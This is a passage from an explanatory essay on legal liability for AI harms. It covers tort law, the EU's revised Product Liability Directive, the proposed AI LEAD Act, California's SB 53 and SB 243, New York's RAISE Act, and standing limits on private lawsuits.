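*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that general law, including tort law, should govern AI with hardly any new statutes. Dickinson expects regulators to guess badly about a fast-moving technology and large companies to shape the rules in their own favor. He also argues that old rules still apply to new inventions, since fraud remains fraud whatever technology is used. The argument is good for chatbots that give bad medical advice, since courts can learn from each case, but much weaker for catastrophic risk, because judge-made law improves by correcting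 mistakes after they have harmed someone.

Liability can also drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s, parents sued the makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. In 1986 Congress created a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without requiring them to prove negligence.

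The same thing could happen to medical chatbots. Under full liability, Parley Inc. would have to pay for the strokes its chatbot causes but would receive nothing for those it prevents, so it might stop answering medical questions even if its answers do more good than harm. So far, though, the lawsuits haven't deterred investors. Anthropic completed the largest initial share sale on record a week after the nonprofits sued it.

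People who worry most about extinction tend to see liability as useful but insufficient. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that liability can be a useful tool but doesn't resolve his "big-picture concerns", according to openparliament.ca. He said the same general-purpose model could help someone discover a drug, hack computers or make a dangerous biological compound, which makes it hard to write liability rules for each sector.

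### The European Union's new rules

Legislatures can make it easier to sue without deciding how dangerous AI is. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does this for software placed on the market from December 9, 2026, by making manufacturers strictly liable for defects and easing the burden of proof.

Suppose Ellen Marsh lived in Lyon and bought the chatbot there in 2027. If she presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a French court could order Parley Inc. to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court would presume that the chatbot was defective if the company refused, if the chatbot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

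Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. Marsh would then have to show only that a defect, or its connection to her stroke, was likely. Parley Inc. could rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

The disclosure duty is a bigger change for Europe than it would be for the United States, where a plausible complaint already leads to discovery. American plaintiffs would gain more from the presumptions, though these wouldn't help everyone. A user whose only evidence is that a chatbot causes a third of all cases of her illness would still struggle to show that it probably caused hers.

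The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or a company's lost profits, and it gives no claim to someone who merely fears a future model. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of business. So the directive should help the families in self-harm cases much more than it would help the four nonprofits.

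### American bills and state laws

The AI LEAD Act would bring some of this to the United States. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill would also require foreign developers to name a U.S. agent to receive lawsuits, which would help victims of models made abroad. Like the EU directive, it covers harm that has already happened.

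States have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk, but have mostly kept private plaintiffs from enforcing them. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties from a large frontier developer that fails to publish its safety plan or report a serious incident. The maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.001% of the funds Anthropic had on hand before its share sale. The law lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation but gives the public no new right to sue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also leaves enforcement to officials, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

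These laws may still help private plaintiffs indirectly by making public more facts that they can use in a complaint. Advocacy groups might also try to enforce SB 53 through California's Unfair Competition Law. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, but the statute doesn't clearly bar others from seeking an injunction. No court appears to have decided whether they can.

When only officials can enforce a law, an attorney general can focus on serious violations, whereas thousands of private plaintiffs might sue over something as minor as a late report. But an official may have too few staff, or may not want to offend a large local employer.

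California took a different approach to companion chatbots, which are designed to keep people company. Under SB 243, in force since January 2026, a person injured by a violation can sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. The $1,000 minimum means she doesn't have to put a dollar value on a small injury, though she must still have been injured.

Congress couldn't remove the injury requirement for federal courts by statute. It could let any American sue a developer that trains a model without a safety test, but under *TransUnion* each plaintiff would still need a concrete injury or, for an injunction, a sufficiently imminent risk of one. Congress can help by recognizing new kinds of injury, but judges decide whether they are concrete.

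State legislatures have more freedom than Congress to decide who can sue, because Article III doesn't bind state courts. Illinois used that freedom in the privacy statute behind the Clearview suits. An amusement park had taken a boy's thumbprint without proper consent, and in 2019 the state's highest court held that he could sue without showing any further harm. A state could let any resident sue a frontier developer over a missing safety plan.

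Such a law can also set damages too high. Illinois lawmakers reduced the damages in 2024, after the hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints.
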